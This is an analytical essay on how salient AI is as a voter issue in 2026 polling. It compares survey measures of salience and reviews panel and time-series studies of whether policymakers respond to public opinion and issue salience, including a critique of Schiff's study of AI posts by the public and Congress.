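Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) offered voters a list of 16 issues. Only 1% chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 3% chose it as the second biggest, compared with 29% and 17% for the cost of living. In its weekly poll for *The Economist*, YouGov asks "Which of these is the most important issue for you?", which is about the respondent rather than the country. Inflation has been the top answer for four years and reached a new high in October 2026, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans'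 top issue* (2026). The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,623 citizens, conducted between 20 and 23 November, also covered whether AI is advancing too quickly and whether the government should regulate it more or less. Because the same people answered the questions about AI and about their most important issue, an analyst can check whether the few who put AI first share the majority's views on it.

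Survey respondents who choose from a list of issues cannot choose one that is missing from it. Portfolio's *Egyértelmű, miért bukott ekkorát Trump* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives results from a survey of 79,000 American voters at the November election. Asked for the most pressing issue, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. These add up to 100%, so someone who voted mainly because of AI would have had to give another answer.

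Far more people name an issue when they can choose several. In Navigator's October poll, 21% included AI when choosing five issues. AP-NORC also asked voters in October what should be a high priority for the next Congress. About four in ten included new laws regulating AI, and about eight in ten included lowering the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. That question mixes salience with opinion because it names a policy. A voter who cares intensely about AI but wants fewer rules would call new laws a low priority and be counted among those who do not care.

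Pew's October rating question avoids this problem by naming only the issue. It gave registered voters 16 issues and asked how important each was to their vote. AI came eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, against 84% for the economy. It was just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and just ahead of climate and the environment (41%). But voters could call any number of issues very important. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight issues.

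*Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports another rating question, which Pew Research Center put to 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, about the same share as were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%). A larger share, 73%, were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods.

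The highest number comes from a May Fox News poll that asked how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation: 40% called it extremely urgent and 37% very urgent.

| What respondents had to do | Poll | AI | Cost of living or nearest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country's top problem, in their own words | Gallup, October 2026 | 1% (technology) | 17% |
| Choose one issue from 16 | Echelon Insights, June 2026 | 1% | 29% |
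| Choose a first and a second issue from 16 | Echelon Insights, June 2026 | 4% | 46% |
| Choose five issues | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 21% | 61% |
| Pick out high priorities for Congress | AP-NORC in the National Herald, October 2026 | about 40% | about 80% |
| Rate each issue's importance to their vote | Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 44% | 84% (economy) |
| Rate their concern about each item | Pew Research Center, September–October 2026 | 50% | 73% (food and goods) |
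| Say how urgent AI regulation is | Fox News, May 2026 | 77% | no comparison |

The cost of living or its nearest equivalent ranks above AI in every poll that includes both. Its lead varies with the question, from 29 to 1 when Echelon asked respondents to choose a single issue to less than 2 to 1 when Pew asked about concern.

Salience is relative, so questions about a single issue, such as the Fox question, overstate it. A voter who would give AI a weight of 0.02 in Wlezien's formula can consistently call its regulation very urgent, since she might say the same about hospital waiting times, bridge repairs and drug prices if asked. Quinnipiac's question about candidates has the same fault because it describes two candidates who differ only on AI, while real candidates also differ on prices, abortion and Trump.

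The right measure depends on what a politician has to decide. A candidate choosing what to talk about in a campaign has to leave out most issues, so the closest match is a survey question that lets respondents choose only one issue from a list, and there AI ranks close to last. But a legislator facing a vote on an AI bill has to take a position whether or not voters put AI first. Pew's 44% is more relevant to that decision because it roughly indicates how many voters might notice the vote. Salience could therefore be too low to get a bill to the floor but high enough to influence the vote on it.

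The choice of measure also matters to researchers, because the measures are not fixed multiples of one another and switching between them does more than rescale the coefficient on salience. Guns and AI both score close to zero in Gallup's table and about 45% in Pew's, while the economy scores high on both. Gallup's question has a further weakness for studying AI over time, because the share of respondents naming AI has stayed at 1% or less throughout 2026, so a doubling of real concern might not show up. Partly for such reasons, researchers also use newspaper coverage and social media posts as substitutes for survey questions.

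### Who cares most

Polls on AI mostly show that the party more supportive of regulation also cares more about the issue, unlike the previous section's example of a small, intense minority outweighing a large majority that cares little. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want stricter regulation (80% against 61% in the Reuters poll), and supporters of Democratic candidates are more likely than supporters of Republican candidates to call AI very important to their vote (54% against 34% in Pew's). If the same pattern holds within each party, weighting each person's opinion by how much they care would increase net support for regulation. Pollsters would have to publish the two answers together to confirm this, since party averages could hide a small group of AI enthusiasts who care a great deal.

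In the Fox poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over called AI regulation urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. Because older Americans vote at higher rates, the issue may count for slightly more on election day than a survey of all adults would suggest.

### Importance and how badly things are going

Pew's figures on the economy suggest that ratings of importance mix salience with dissatisfaction, as Wlezien said of the most-important-problem question. Shortly before the 2022 midterms, when Joe Biden was president, 92% of Republican voters and 65% of Democratic voters called the economy very important to their vote. In 2026, under Trump, the figures were 82% and 88%. Between October 2022 and October 2026, the share of Republicans who thought the economy was in excellent or good shape rose from 9% to 36%, while among Democrats it fell from 26% to 9%. Democrats probably rated the economy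 as more important in 2026 because they thought it was doing badly and blamed a president they opposed, not because they had come to value prosperity more.

AI's low scores could therefore mean that people do not care much about it, or that they care but have not yet been harmed by it. The difference matters for forecasting, because only in the second case would a serious accident quickly raise AI's score. Likewise, if the share of people naming AI fell after Congress passed a strict law, voters might be satisfied rather than indifferent.

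Suppose government responds to the product of opinion and true salience, as in Soroka and Wlezien's equation. Opinion is the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have, and salience is the weight they put on the issue. In one country the gap is 2 and the weight on AI is 0.4. In another the gap is 8 and the weight is 0.1. The product is 0.8 in both, so the model predicts the same response. Wlezien treats answers to the most-important-problem question as weight times gap, so that measure is also 0.8 in both countries. A researcher who uses it in place of the weight in the interaction term counts the gap twice and gets 1.6 for the first country and 6.4 for the second, a fourfold difference in pressure where there is none.

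### What has changed since 2023

Pollsters must keep a question the same to track a trend, but small changes are common. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* notes that until June 2025 respondents rated how important each issue was, then chose among those they had rated equally. Since then they have chosen from the full list, so any jump in an issue's score around that month could come from the new procedure. Echelon offered 15 issues in its *February 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* and 16 in June, a change large enough to affect the result for an issue that scores only 1%.

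Fear for jobs has risen. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Pew has asked for longer about a related worry, that people who want to work will be unable to find jobs. The share very concerned about this was 30% in January 2023, 31% a year later, 40% in September 2024 and 48% in October 2026. Pew's question does not mention AI, and many other things affect the job market. But if people come to blame AI for unemployment in general, as Leicht expects, this worry would add to that blame.

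Public opinion can change on one AI risk while staying stable on another. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Over the same period, the share who thought the government should not use AI to choose the targets of military strikes rose from 49% to 57%. The United States went to war with Iran between the two polls, which may explain some of the rise.

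The Blue Rose presentation from early 2026 ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance and described it as the issue that had gained most over the previous year. The gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because an issue near the bottom has more room to rise than one at the top. It is also consistent with the flat trend in Gallup's polling, since someone can move AI from thirtieth place to fifteenth and still never name it as the country's top problem.

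Other issues show that a court ruling or a dramatic month of news can multiply the number of people who name a problem, and that the number can fall just as quickly. AP-NORC asks people each December to list up to five problems they want the government to work on in the coming year. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 4% named abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year earlier. The share was 2% in 2020, before the Supreme Court removed the national right to abortion. In Gallup's monthly polls, the share naming immigration fell from 20% to 8% between February and May 2026.

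### Other countries

American voters, like people in many other countries, put the economy first. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) reports how adults in 107 countries and areas answered an open question about their country's most pressing problem. The leading answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety. In the median country, 23% of adults named the economy and 10% named work, which includes unemployment, according to Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world’s concerns, report finds* (2026). Young adults in rich countries were especially worried about the economy. In the United States, 32% of people aged 15 to 34 named it, compared with 13% of those aged 55 and over.

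A government that wants to act on AI therefore faces much the same competition for attention in most places. But the survey is a poor tool for ranking countries by concern about AI, because fears about automation are counted under "work" and fears about chatbots or deepfakes could be counted under several headings. Comparing AI laws across countries would need a question that names AI, requires people to weigh it against other issues, and has the same wording everywhere.

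### Polls and the actions of government

These surveys cannot show that a government acted because of public opinion. Nor can they show that opinion has no effect, even though most Americans wanted stricter rules in October 2026 and Congress had passed none. In the simple version of the opinion-plus-salience account, the number of new measures was 10·O·S, where O is net support and S is salience. With Navigator's net support of 0.54 and Gallup's salience of 0.01, the formula predicts about 0.05 new measures, close to the zero that Congress passed. With Pew's salience of 0.44, it predicts 2.4, and the same inaction would count against the account. The multiplier of 10 was only an illustration. To estimate the real one, researchers have to compare figures like these with the policies that governments adopted, in enough places or years for both opinion and salience to vary.

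## Panel studies that test opinion against salience in climate and other policies

AI regulation is so recent that researchers have few governments and few years to compare, so the best statistical tests of opinion against salience come from other issues. Climate change is the closest match. From the mid-1990s to 2010, it mattered less to most voters in rich countries than unemployment or welfare, while the public debate leaned towards more government action. *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?* (Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer, 2021) is a panel study, which follows several places over several years. It covers the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain from 1995 to 2010, and estimates how the number of new climate policies varied with opinion, salience and the product of the two.

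They concluded that policymakers responded to opinion "rather than to the mere salience of the climate issue". Their coefficients support this for particular kinds of climate policy, such as rules on buildings. For climate policy as a whole, the coefficients for opinion and salience are about equal.

### Newspapers in place of polls

The team measured public opinion with newspapers instead of the usual polls. Schaffer says there is virtually no polling on climate policy from that period, according to *Public opinion drives climate policy*, a summary from the SNSF, the Swiss science foundation that supported the study. *How to measure public demand for policies when there is no appropriate survey data?* (Oehl, Schaffer and Bernauer, 2017) explains the method in detail. The team chose two national newspapers in each country, one conservative and one liberal, and downloaded articles containing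 at least five keywords about climate change and climate policy. Nine research assistants read about 80,000 articles and kept about 24,000 as relevant.

Salience here is the percentage of a newspaper's articles that are about climate change. It averaged 0.20% and ranged from 0.02% to 1.12%. In 2007 it was about six times as high in Canada as in Spain or Italy.

The opinion measure is a ratio:

opinion = (claims for more climate protection − claims against) ÷ all claims

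A claim is a statement by a person or organisation about what someone else should do in future. Calls to keep things as they are count as claims against. The coders left out statements by government officials, because otherwise a minister's speeches would have counted as public pressure on the minister. The average score was 0.62, which is the score for a year with 81 claims for and 19 against.

One reason to take this measure seriously is that politicians often judge the public mood from the press. Oehl and colleagues cite research on the 1930s and 1940s in which 86% of congressmen relied on newspapers to gauge opinion. If ministers act on what they think voters want, press coverage may influence their decisions more directly than polls they haven't seen.

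Newspapers are a weak measure of voters' opinion because voters do not write most of their content. Oehl and colleagues accept that published opinion differs from polled opinion and could be called elite opinion, since journalists select it. Schaffer and colleagues give two examples of claims: the American National Academies calling for emission cuts, and local politicians, tribes, preservationists and businesses objecting to a wind farm. Many other claims came from readers' letters, but the ratio gives a letter the same weight as a lobby's press release. A positive coefficient on opinion could therefore also support the organised-interest account, if the best-organised groups both dominate newspaper coverage and get the policies they ask for.

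The checks against surveys do not settle whether the ratio captures what people want done. In the United States, the share of people who named the environment as the most important problem predicted published opinion in the next period fairly well. But that question measures salience mixed with dissatisfaction, so it is a poor test. Oehl and colleagues found that climate coverage in the *New York Times* and *USA Today* rose and fell together but the balance of claims in the two papers did not, which they attribute partly to editorial preferences.

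Coders also found claims harder to judge than relevance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement with a master coding of 63 articles was between 0.55 and 0.70 for claims and above 0.9 for relevance. Random coding errors usually pull a coefficient towards zero, so they more likely hid an effect of opinion than created one. This counts in favour of Schaffer and colleagues' finding, because opinion did well even though salience was measured more reliably.

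The outcome is the number of new national climate policies a country adopted in a year, which averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0 to 16. The team recorded whether each country adopted a tax, tax incentive, regulation, label or subsidy aimed at each of six targets: renewable energy, fossil fuels, private transport, public transport, buildings and appliances. Both laws and executive orders count. A label on refrigerators adds as much to the total as a tax on coal, and repeals do not reduce it.

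### Results for climate policy as a whole

Schaffer and colleagues included both the previous year's levels of opinion and salience and the changes since then, because politicians might react to steady pressure or to a sudden increase in it. They also controlled for the number of climate policies already in place. The table gives their results for all policies together (89 country-years) and for each of the six targets. "n.s." marks coefficients not significant at the 0.05 level.

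| | All policies, no products | All policies, with products | Separate targets, with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, previous year | 5.77 | 4.27 | 0.41 |
| Change in opinion | 5.91 | 6.18 | 0.39 |
| Salience, previous year | 3.71 | −1.59 (n.s.) | −0.41 (n.s.) |
| Change in salience | 6.01 (n.s.) | 5.17 | −0.20 (n.s.) |
| Opinion × salience, previous year | not included | 10.32 (n.s.) | 0.43 (n.s.) |
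| Change in opinion × change in salience | not included | −5.24 (n.s.) | 2.99 |
| Observations | 89 | 89 | 534 |

In the middle column, 4.27 is the effect of the previous year's opinion where salience is zero. At any other level, the effect is

4.27 + 10.32 × salience

A move from evenly split claims to unanimous support goes with 4.5 extra policies at the lowest salience in the data (0.02), 6.3 at the average (0.20) and 15.8 at the highest (1.12). That is a very large shift in opinion. A more typical one is 0.19, the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how far country-years usually lie from the average. A rise of that size, from 81% to about 90% of claims in favour, goes with 0.9 extra policies at the lowest salience, 1.2 at the average and 3.0 at the highest.

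This result seems to fit the opinion-plus-salience account. The 10.32 is close to the multiplier of 10 in the simple version of that account only by coincidence, since salience here is a percentage of newspaper articles. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 7.7, so the data are consistent with any coefficient from roughly −5 to 25. At −5, opinion would have no effect at the highest salience.

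Schaffer and colleagues argue from a graph of predicted values that salience strengthens the effect of opinion. But the graph comes from the same estimates, so it cannot make the difference more certain. Adding controls such as the party in power raises the coefficient slightly, to between 10.8 and 13.0. It is significant at the 0.10 level in three of those five models and at the 0.05 level in none.

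### Whether opinion outweighs salience

The case against "mere salience" rests partly on the −1.59 in the middle column. This is the effect of the previous year's salience when opinion is zero, which means that claims for and against climate protection are equal. In every country-year in the data, claims for outnumbered claims against, and the lowest opinion score was 0.09. At average opinion (0.62), the effect of salience is −1.59 + (10.32 × 0.62) = 4.8 extra policies for each extra percentage point of coverage.

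Opinion and salience have different units, so their effects are compared here per standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in opinion is associated with 1.2 more policies at average salience, and an increase of one standard deviation in salience (0.21) is associated with 1.0 more at average opinion. Both figures are estimates from a small sample. In all five models with controls, the same calculation gives salience at least as large an effect as opinion.

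Other parts of the results favour opinion. The change in opinion is significant in every model with controls, and the change in salience in four of the five. The data cover only six countries, and years within a country resemble each other, so the 89 country-years hold much less information than 89 independent cases would. With so few groups, researchers often require a coefficient to be at least 2.57 times its standard error, instead of the usual 1.96. By that rule, both opinion coefficients pass in the model without products and neither salience coefficient does. With the products included, only the change in opinion passes. But the two effects may be the same size even if opinion passes and salience narrowly fails, so researchers would have to test the difference between them to show that opinion outweighs salience.

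The change in opinion is also measured over the same year as the policies, which makes it hard to tell which came first. Suppose a government announces a plan in January, supporters fill the newspapers with praise in spring, and parliament passes the plan in autumn. Opinion and policy would rise together even though the government moved first. Schaffer and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out officials' statements and claims made about a policy after its adoption. The data may still show policy influencing opinion. In Italy, published opinion fell suddenly in 2008, after a large number of adoptions in 2007, which they read as a hint of thermostatic feedback.

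Lasting differences between countries could also explain part of the result. The model accounts for 65% of the variation between the six countries' averages but only 13% of the variation within countries over time. *Climate belief and issue salience* (2021), which used European survey data, reports that climate salience is higher in richer countries. If richer countries also have larger ministries that write more rules, salience and policy would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

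Governments with more left-wing ministers also adopted more policies. Each extra percentage point of cabinet posts held by the left was associated with 0.04 more policies a year, or four more a year for a wholly left-wing cabinet than for one with no left-wing ministers. That difference is larger than the one associated with a typical change in opinion or salience.

### Results for separate climate targets

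Schaffer and colleagues then split each country-year into the six targets, which gave 534 observations. They sorted articles by keyword, so claims about solar power counted towards renewable energy and claims about insulation towards buildings. This is a harder test, because a responsive government should adopt the kind of climate policy people are asking for, not just any policy that makes it look active.

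In this test, a shift from evenly split to unanimously favourable claims about a target was associated with about 0.4 more policies on it the next year, compared with an average of about 0.5. Salience predicted policy much less well than it did for climate policy as a whole. When the model included salience but not opinion, higher coverage of a target was associated with fewer policies on it the next year. When the products of opinion and salience were included, the effect of the previous year's salience was −0.41 + (0.43 × opinion), which is about zero even when every claim is in favour. Salience alone would not easily explain these results.

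The significant interaction at this level is between the change in opinion and the change in salience. If coverage of a target rises by 0.1 percentage points, the coefficient on a change in opinion increases from 0.39 to 0.69. This supports the idea that politicians follow opinion more closely when a topic is gaining attention. However, the opinion-plus-salience account uses a slightly different interaction, between the level of opinion and the level of salience. The product of two changes is also positive when opinion and salience both fall, and no account predicts that this should encourage new policies.

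The larger number of observations adds less than it seems to, since they still come from six countries. The model also explains about 7% of the variation overall. Schaffer and colleagues found that governments in majoritarian systems followed opinion on each target much more closely than governments under proportional representation. But with six countries, this is largely a comparison of North America with continental Europe, and they warn that other differences between the countries could explain the result.

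### Climate policy and gay rights in American states

Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018), in *The importance of salience*, studied climate policy in the American states and gave salience a larger role than opinion. States adopted more climate policies where the issue was more salient to the public. The study divided salience into issue attention and problem status, and found that combinations of the two strengthened the link with policy.

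The conflict with Schaffer and colleagues is partly a matter of definition. People who consider climate change a serious problem usually want the government to do more about it, so problem status includes some of what Schaffer and colleagues call opinion. If Wlezien's objection to the most-important-problem question also applies here, the combined effect of attention and problem status looks much like an interaction between salience and opinion. Newspaper coverage is a purer measure of attention, and this kind of salience had the weaker effect at the level of separate targets.

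Two older studies that Schaffer and colleagues review also point to a combination of opinion and salience. Agnone studied American environmental policy from 1960 to 1998 and found that opinion influenced it once the analysis accounted for protests, which raise an issue's salience. Dolšak and Houston found that state legislatures were more active on climate change when newspapers discussed its consequences, which suggests that the content of coverage matters as well as the amount.

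The clearest evidence that opinion affects policy more when an issue is salient comes from research on gay rights. Lax and Phillips (2009), in *Gay Rights in the States*, combined national surveys with a statistical model to estimate each state's support for eight policies: same-sex marriage, civil unions, protection from discrimination in employment and in housing, hate crimes, second-parent adoption, health benefits for same-sex partners, and sodomy laws. State policy closely followed opinion on the specific policy, even after Lax and Phillips controlled for interest-group pressure and for the ideology of voters and elected officials. This opinion had much more influence when the policy was salient, both directly and relative to voters' general ideology.

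This design improves on the newspaper measure by taking opinion data from voters instead of the people journalists quote, and by controlling for interest groups, which addresses the organised-interest account. Policies such as same-sex marriage and protection from being fired also differed greatly in popularity, so salience could work against a proposal as well as for it, whereas published opinion in the climate data always favoured action. The design's limitation is that it covers subjects the public can judge fairly easily. Most people can form a view on same-sex marriage without reading a technical brief, and they can tell whether their state allows it.

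Lax and Phillips also distinguished responsiveness, where more public support makes adoption more likely, from congruence, where policy matches what the majority wants. If 55% of people support a law in one state, 65% in another and 75% in a third, and only the third adopts it, policy is responsive but two majorities do not get what they want. On some gay rights policies, even clear supermajority support was apparently not enough for adoption. Where policy and majority opinion disagreed, policy was usually more conservative. In a 2012 study, Lax and Phillips again found that policy was more responsive to opinion, and more often matched the majority, on salient issues.

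If Congress ignores majority support for stricter AI rules, its policy is not congruent with public opinion, but that alone doesn't show whether policy is responsive to opinion. Testing responsiveness requires comparing places or times with different levels of support.

### Welfare programmes in Western Europe

*When do salient social issues affect the generosity of welfare programmes?* (Fernandes, 2025) tests the same idea on spending in 14 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Salience is the percentage of people who named unemployment, pensions, health care or education when a European Commission survey asked for the most important issues facing their country. Opinion is a general index of whether the public wants government to do more or less in the economy than it does now. The outcome is the percentage change in inflation-adjusted spending per potential beneficiary.

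Fernandes compared each country only with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as their electoral systems. The data cover about 210 country-years for each programme. The table shows how much faster spending grew, in percentage points, for each extra percentage point of people who named the issue. "Low" means the public was less keen on government spending than in 90% of country-years, and "high" means it was keener than in 90% of them.

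| Programme | Low support, after 1 year | High support, after 1 year | Low support, after 3 years | High support, after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | −0.05 (n.s.) | 0.27 | −0.09 (n.s.) | 0.70 |
| Health care | −0.02 (n.s.) | 0.25 | −0.14 (n.s.) | 0.76 |
| Education | −0.26 | 0.45 | −0.39 | 0.83 |
| Unemployment benefits | 0.05 (n.s.) | −0.24 (n.s.) | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |

When the share of people naming health care as a concern rose by 10 percentage points in a country with high support for spending, health spending per person grew by an additional 7.6 percentage points over three years. This effect is large, since the average growth over three years was 4.6%. In a country with low support, the same rise in concern had no detectable effect.

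Education gives the strongest evidence against the salience-only account. When the public was sceptical of spending, greater concern about education was associated with cuts, which that account does not predict. Spending on pensions and health care followed public opinion only when the public wanted more of it. Fernandes attributes this to the political strength of those who would lose from cuts, such as pensioners and health workers, who are numerous and organised and who vote.

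Unemployment was by far the most salient of the four issues, named by 42% of people on average, but concern about it had no effect on benefits. Fernandes suggests that the unemployed are too few and too poorly organised to reward a government for higher benefits. Governments may also have responded with measures the study did not count, such as changes to labour law. Concern about a problem does not show which policy people expect in response.

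At average salience, a public that wanted more spending was associated with slightly slower growth in health spending the following year. The association was positive only where about 29% or more of people named health care, compared with an average of 19%. The thermostat may explain the negative association, which would then have little to do with responsiveness. Because the index measures what people want relative to current policy, years of cuts could increase support for spending while the cuts continue. Fernandes does not claim to have established cause and effect. The index also covers the role of government in general, so it may not detect a public that wants more spending on hospitals and less on everything else.

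### How far these results carry over to AI

Together, the studies make a combined effect of opinion and salience more plausible than an effect of salience alone. The interaction between opinion and salience is strong in the work on gay rights, pensions, health care and education, but weak or uncertain in the six-country climate study. These findings would apply to AI only if three conditions held.

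To follow public opinion on AI, politicians would have to be able to tell what the public wants. This is easy on questions such as whether to allow same-sex marriage or spend more on hospitals. The closest counterparts on AI are simple proposals, such as banning deepfakes in political campaigns or refusing to let a data centre be built. Measures such as federal preemption are less comparable because poll results on them change with the wording of the question.

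The balance of organised interests would also have to be similar. In Western Europe, well-organised groups stood to lose from welfare cuts, and governments resisted public pressure to make those cuts. With AI, the well-organised groups that stand to lose from regulation are the companies that would pay for it. By the same logic, a government might respond weakly to an attentive public that wants stricter rules and strongly to one that wants looser rules. Climate policy is a partial guide because fossil-fuel companies also had much to lose, but the climate study did not measure their influence separately.

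Governments would also need enough time to respond. The effects on health spending tripled between the first year and the third. If a study of AI laws ended in 2026, it might find no effect of opinion only because legislatures had not finished their work.

### What an AI version of the panel would need

Applying the newspaper method to AI would create new problems. Nearly every article about climate change describes a problem, while many articles about AI cover products, share prices or school exams. A count of AI articles would rise with each product launch, even if nobody worried more about the risks. The coders would have to count only coverage of AI risk and separate its parts, such as jobs, children, data centres and loss of control. The opinion ratio is also flawed, because the coders would record an interview in which the head of an AI company called for regulation as a claim in favour,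 with the same weight as a letter from a worried parent.

A better design would borrow from several of these studies:

- **Opinion.** Researchers would estimate support for each proposal in each state or country from surveys, as Lax and Phillips did, and include unpopular proposals as well as popular ones.
- **Salience.** Pollsters would ask one comparable survey question in every place each year, with search data or coverage of AI risk as a check.
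- **Policy.** The outcome would be net new regulation, sorted by target. A count of adoptions alone would treat a law that blocks state regulation as one more AI policy.
- **Interests.** The model would include company lobbying and campaign spending in each place, so that a link between opinion and policy could not simply reflect what firms wanted.
- **Common events.** The model would compare places within the same year, so that a single alarming incident could not create a false link between concern and laws. Members of the European Union also share some of their law, so they would count as fewer separate cases than their number suggests.

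The panel would also have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the 0.05 level requires a true coefficient about 2.8 times its standard error. In the climate study, the coefficient of 10.32 was only 1.34 times its standard error. If that estimate were correct, confirming it would take more than four times as much data, or about 400 country-years (26 countries over 16 years). All fifty American states from 2023 to 2026 would supply 200 state-years. Opinion on AI also varies less than researchers would like, so they would need even more data. Splitting AI into targets would help if opinion differed between them, since Americans have firmer views about data centres near their homes than about treaties on advanced models.

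## Studies of attention to AI in Congress and parliaments

There are too few AI laws for a panel of that size, but politicians' posts and speeches about AI are numerous enough to study. Public pressure should also show up in them before it shows up in laws, because talking about AI takes less effort than passing a law. *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the yearly index from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the number in 2016. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which is updated monthly, listed inquiries, reports, working groups and similar activity in 68 countries by May 2026.

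The public did not necessarily cause this growth, because AI companies, news coverage and the technology itself all grew over the same years. Researchers test whether politicians follow the public or the reverse by looking at whose attention to AI changes first.

### How a time-series study tests who leads

A time series is a list of measurements of the same thing at regular intervals, such as the number of posts about AI that members of Congress send each week. Two series that both rise for years will be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other, as the heights of two unrelated children are. Researchers therefore often compare changes from one week to the next instead of totals. The simplest test is a regression:

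yₜ = β₀ + β₁·xₜ + εₜ

Here y is the change in congressional posts in week t, x is the change in public posts in the same week, and ε is everything else. An ordinary regression assumes that ε in one week is unrelated to ε in the next. Weekly counts often break this assumption because a burst of posts about a hearing can continue into the following week, which leads the researcher to misjudge how certain the result is. An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model describes ε with three numbers, which give how many past values matter, how many times to convert totals into changes, and how many past surprises matter. An ARIMA (0,1,1) model uses no past values, one conversion into changes and one past surprise.

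This regression compares the two series within the same week, so it cannot show which moved first. A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts each series from the past values of all of them. Suppose C and P are congressional and public posts above their normal levels, and a researcher estimates:

Cₜ = 0.3·Cₜ₋₁ + 0.2·Pₜ₋₁

Pₜ = 0.5·Pₜ₋₁

The 0.2 means that ten extra public posts this week go with two extra congressional posts next week, after allowing for how much Congress was already posting. The equation for public posts doesn't include congressional posts, so in this example Congress follows the public.

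Because the effects carry over from week to week, researchers usually report an impulse response, which they calculate by raising one series once and running the equations forward. If public posts jump by 10, congressional posts are 2 above normal after one week, 1.6 after two and 0.98 after three, a cumulative response of about 4.6. A related calculation, the variance decomposition, estimates how much of the unpredictable movement in one series comes from unexpected changes in another.

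In all of these methods, "lead" means "help to predict". Umbrella sales, for example, may lead rainfall by a few hours without causing it.

### Public and congressional posts about AI, 2017 to 2019

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, applied these methods to AI. The data cover January 2017 to December 2019, before ChatGPT, and come from three groups:

- **The public:** 4.9 million posts on Twitter (now X) that used the hashtag #AI.
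- **Congress:** 1,477 posts about AI by members of the House and Senate.
- **The news media:** 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned "artificial intelligence".

Schiff also used keyword lists to sort the posts by issue frame. Words such as "growth", "business" and "invest" marked the innovation frame. "Bias", "privacy" and "safe" marked the ethics frame, and "China", "arms race" and "military" marked the competition frame. A post could belong to more than one frame or to none.

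The table gives the main results. Each effect is the number of extra congressional posts in a week when public posts were one standard deviation higher, and the percentage is that number as a share of congressional posts in an average week.

| Frame | Public posts | Congressional posts | Extra congressional posts per week | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
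| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 189,640 | 187 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

News coverage had a smaller association with congressional attention to AI. A one-standard-deviation rise in *New York Times* articles was associated with 13.1% more congressional posts (p = 0.024). In a vector autoregression with all three series, public posts explained about 9 to 10% of the variance in congressional attention, and *New York Times* coverage explained 4 to 5%. Congressional posts and *New York Times* coverage together explained only 1 to 2% of the variance in public attention.

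Schiff concludes that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI only when people discuss AI in general or its economic side. This conflicts with a common hope among advocates of public participation that ordinary people will bring ethical concerns to a debate that experts and companies dominate.

### Weaknesses in the evidence that the public leads

The 22.4% comes from posts in the same week, so it does not show that public attention came first. When Schiff used public posts from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects were smaller and not significant.

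Schiff argues that the link is mostly one-sided, because a similar rise in congressional posts went with only 2.4% more public posts. But the p-values from the two regressions are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002), as they are for ethics (0.149 and 0.161) and competition (0.733 and 0.694), as one would expect if both regressions measure the same correlation in opposite directions. The percentages differ because Congress posts so little. An increase from 6 congressional posts to 8 is a rise of a third, while 1,000 extra public posts are a rise of about 3%. Even if congressional posts arrived at random, the weekly count would typically vary by about 2.6 posts around its average of 6.66, or 39%.

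The VAR offers better evidence of a one-sided link because it uses past values, but it is not conclusive. Schiff's impulse responses are orthogonal, meaning that the researcher ranks the series and attributes any movement they share in the same week to the higher-ranked one. If public posts rank above congressional posts, the same-week correlation counts as public influence. The figure of 9 to 10% probably also depends on this ranking.

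The weekly counts are also small. Members of Congress sent about 1.1 million posts in these three years, of which roughly one in 750 concerned AI, and more than half of the members who posted never mentioned it. An effect of 1.49 posts a week across Congress could come from one or two press officers. The percentage is uncertain too, because Schiff calculates percentages from an average of 6.66 posts a week, but a total of 1,477 posts over three years is about 9.4 a week. With 9.4 as the base, the rise is 16%.

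Schiff checked the results by estimating the effect on each member separately. The estimate was 1.10 extra posts a week for Congress as a whole, close to the main result, but 5.45 for the 42 members who had posted about AI at least ten times. Both figures could be right only if the other members posted less about AI when the public posted more, which seems unlikely.

### Whether the frames really differ

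The claim that the public influences innovation but not ethics rests on one effect being statistically significant and the other not. As with opinion and salience in the climate study, this does not show that the two effects differ. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.19 posts for innovation and 0.18 for ethics. The estimates differ by 0.20 posts, with a standard error of about 0.26 if they are independent. The data are therefore consistent with equal influence on both.

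Innovation and competition differ more clearly, by 0.43 posts with a standard error of about 0.21. But even these two are not significantly different as percentages of an average week, because Congress posted so rarely about competition.

When Schiff checked 1,000 public posts by hand, the keywords had found 95% of those about innovation but only 70% of those about ethics. Missing posts add noise to the weekly counts, which tends to make a real link harder to detect, especially for the ethics frame.

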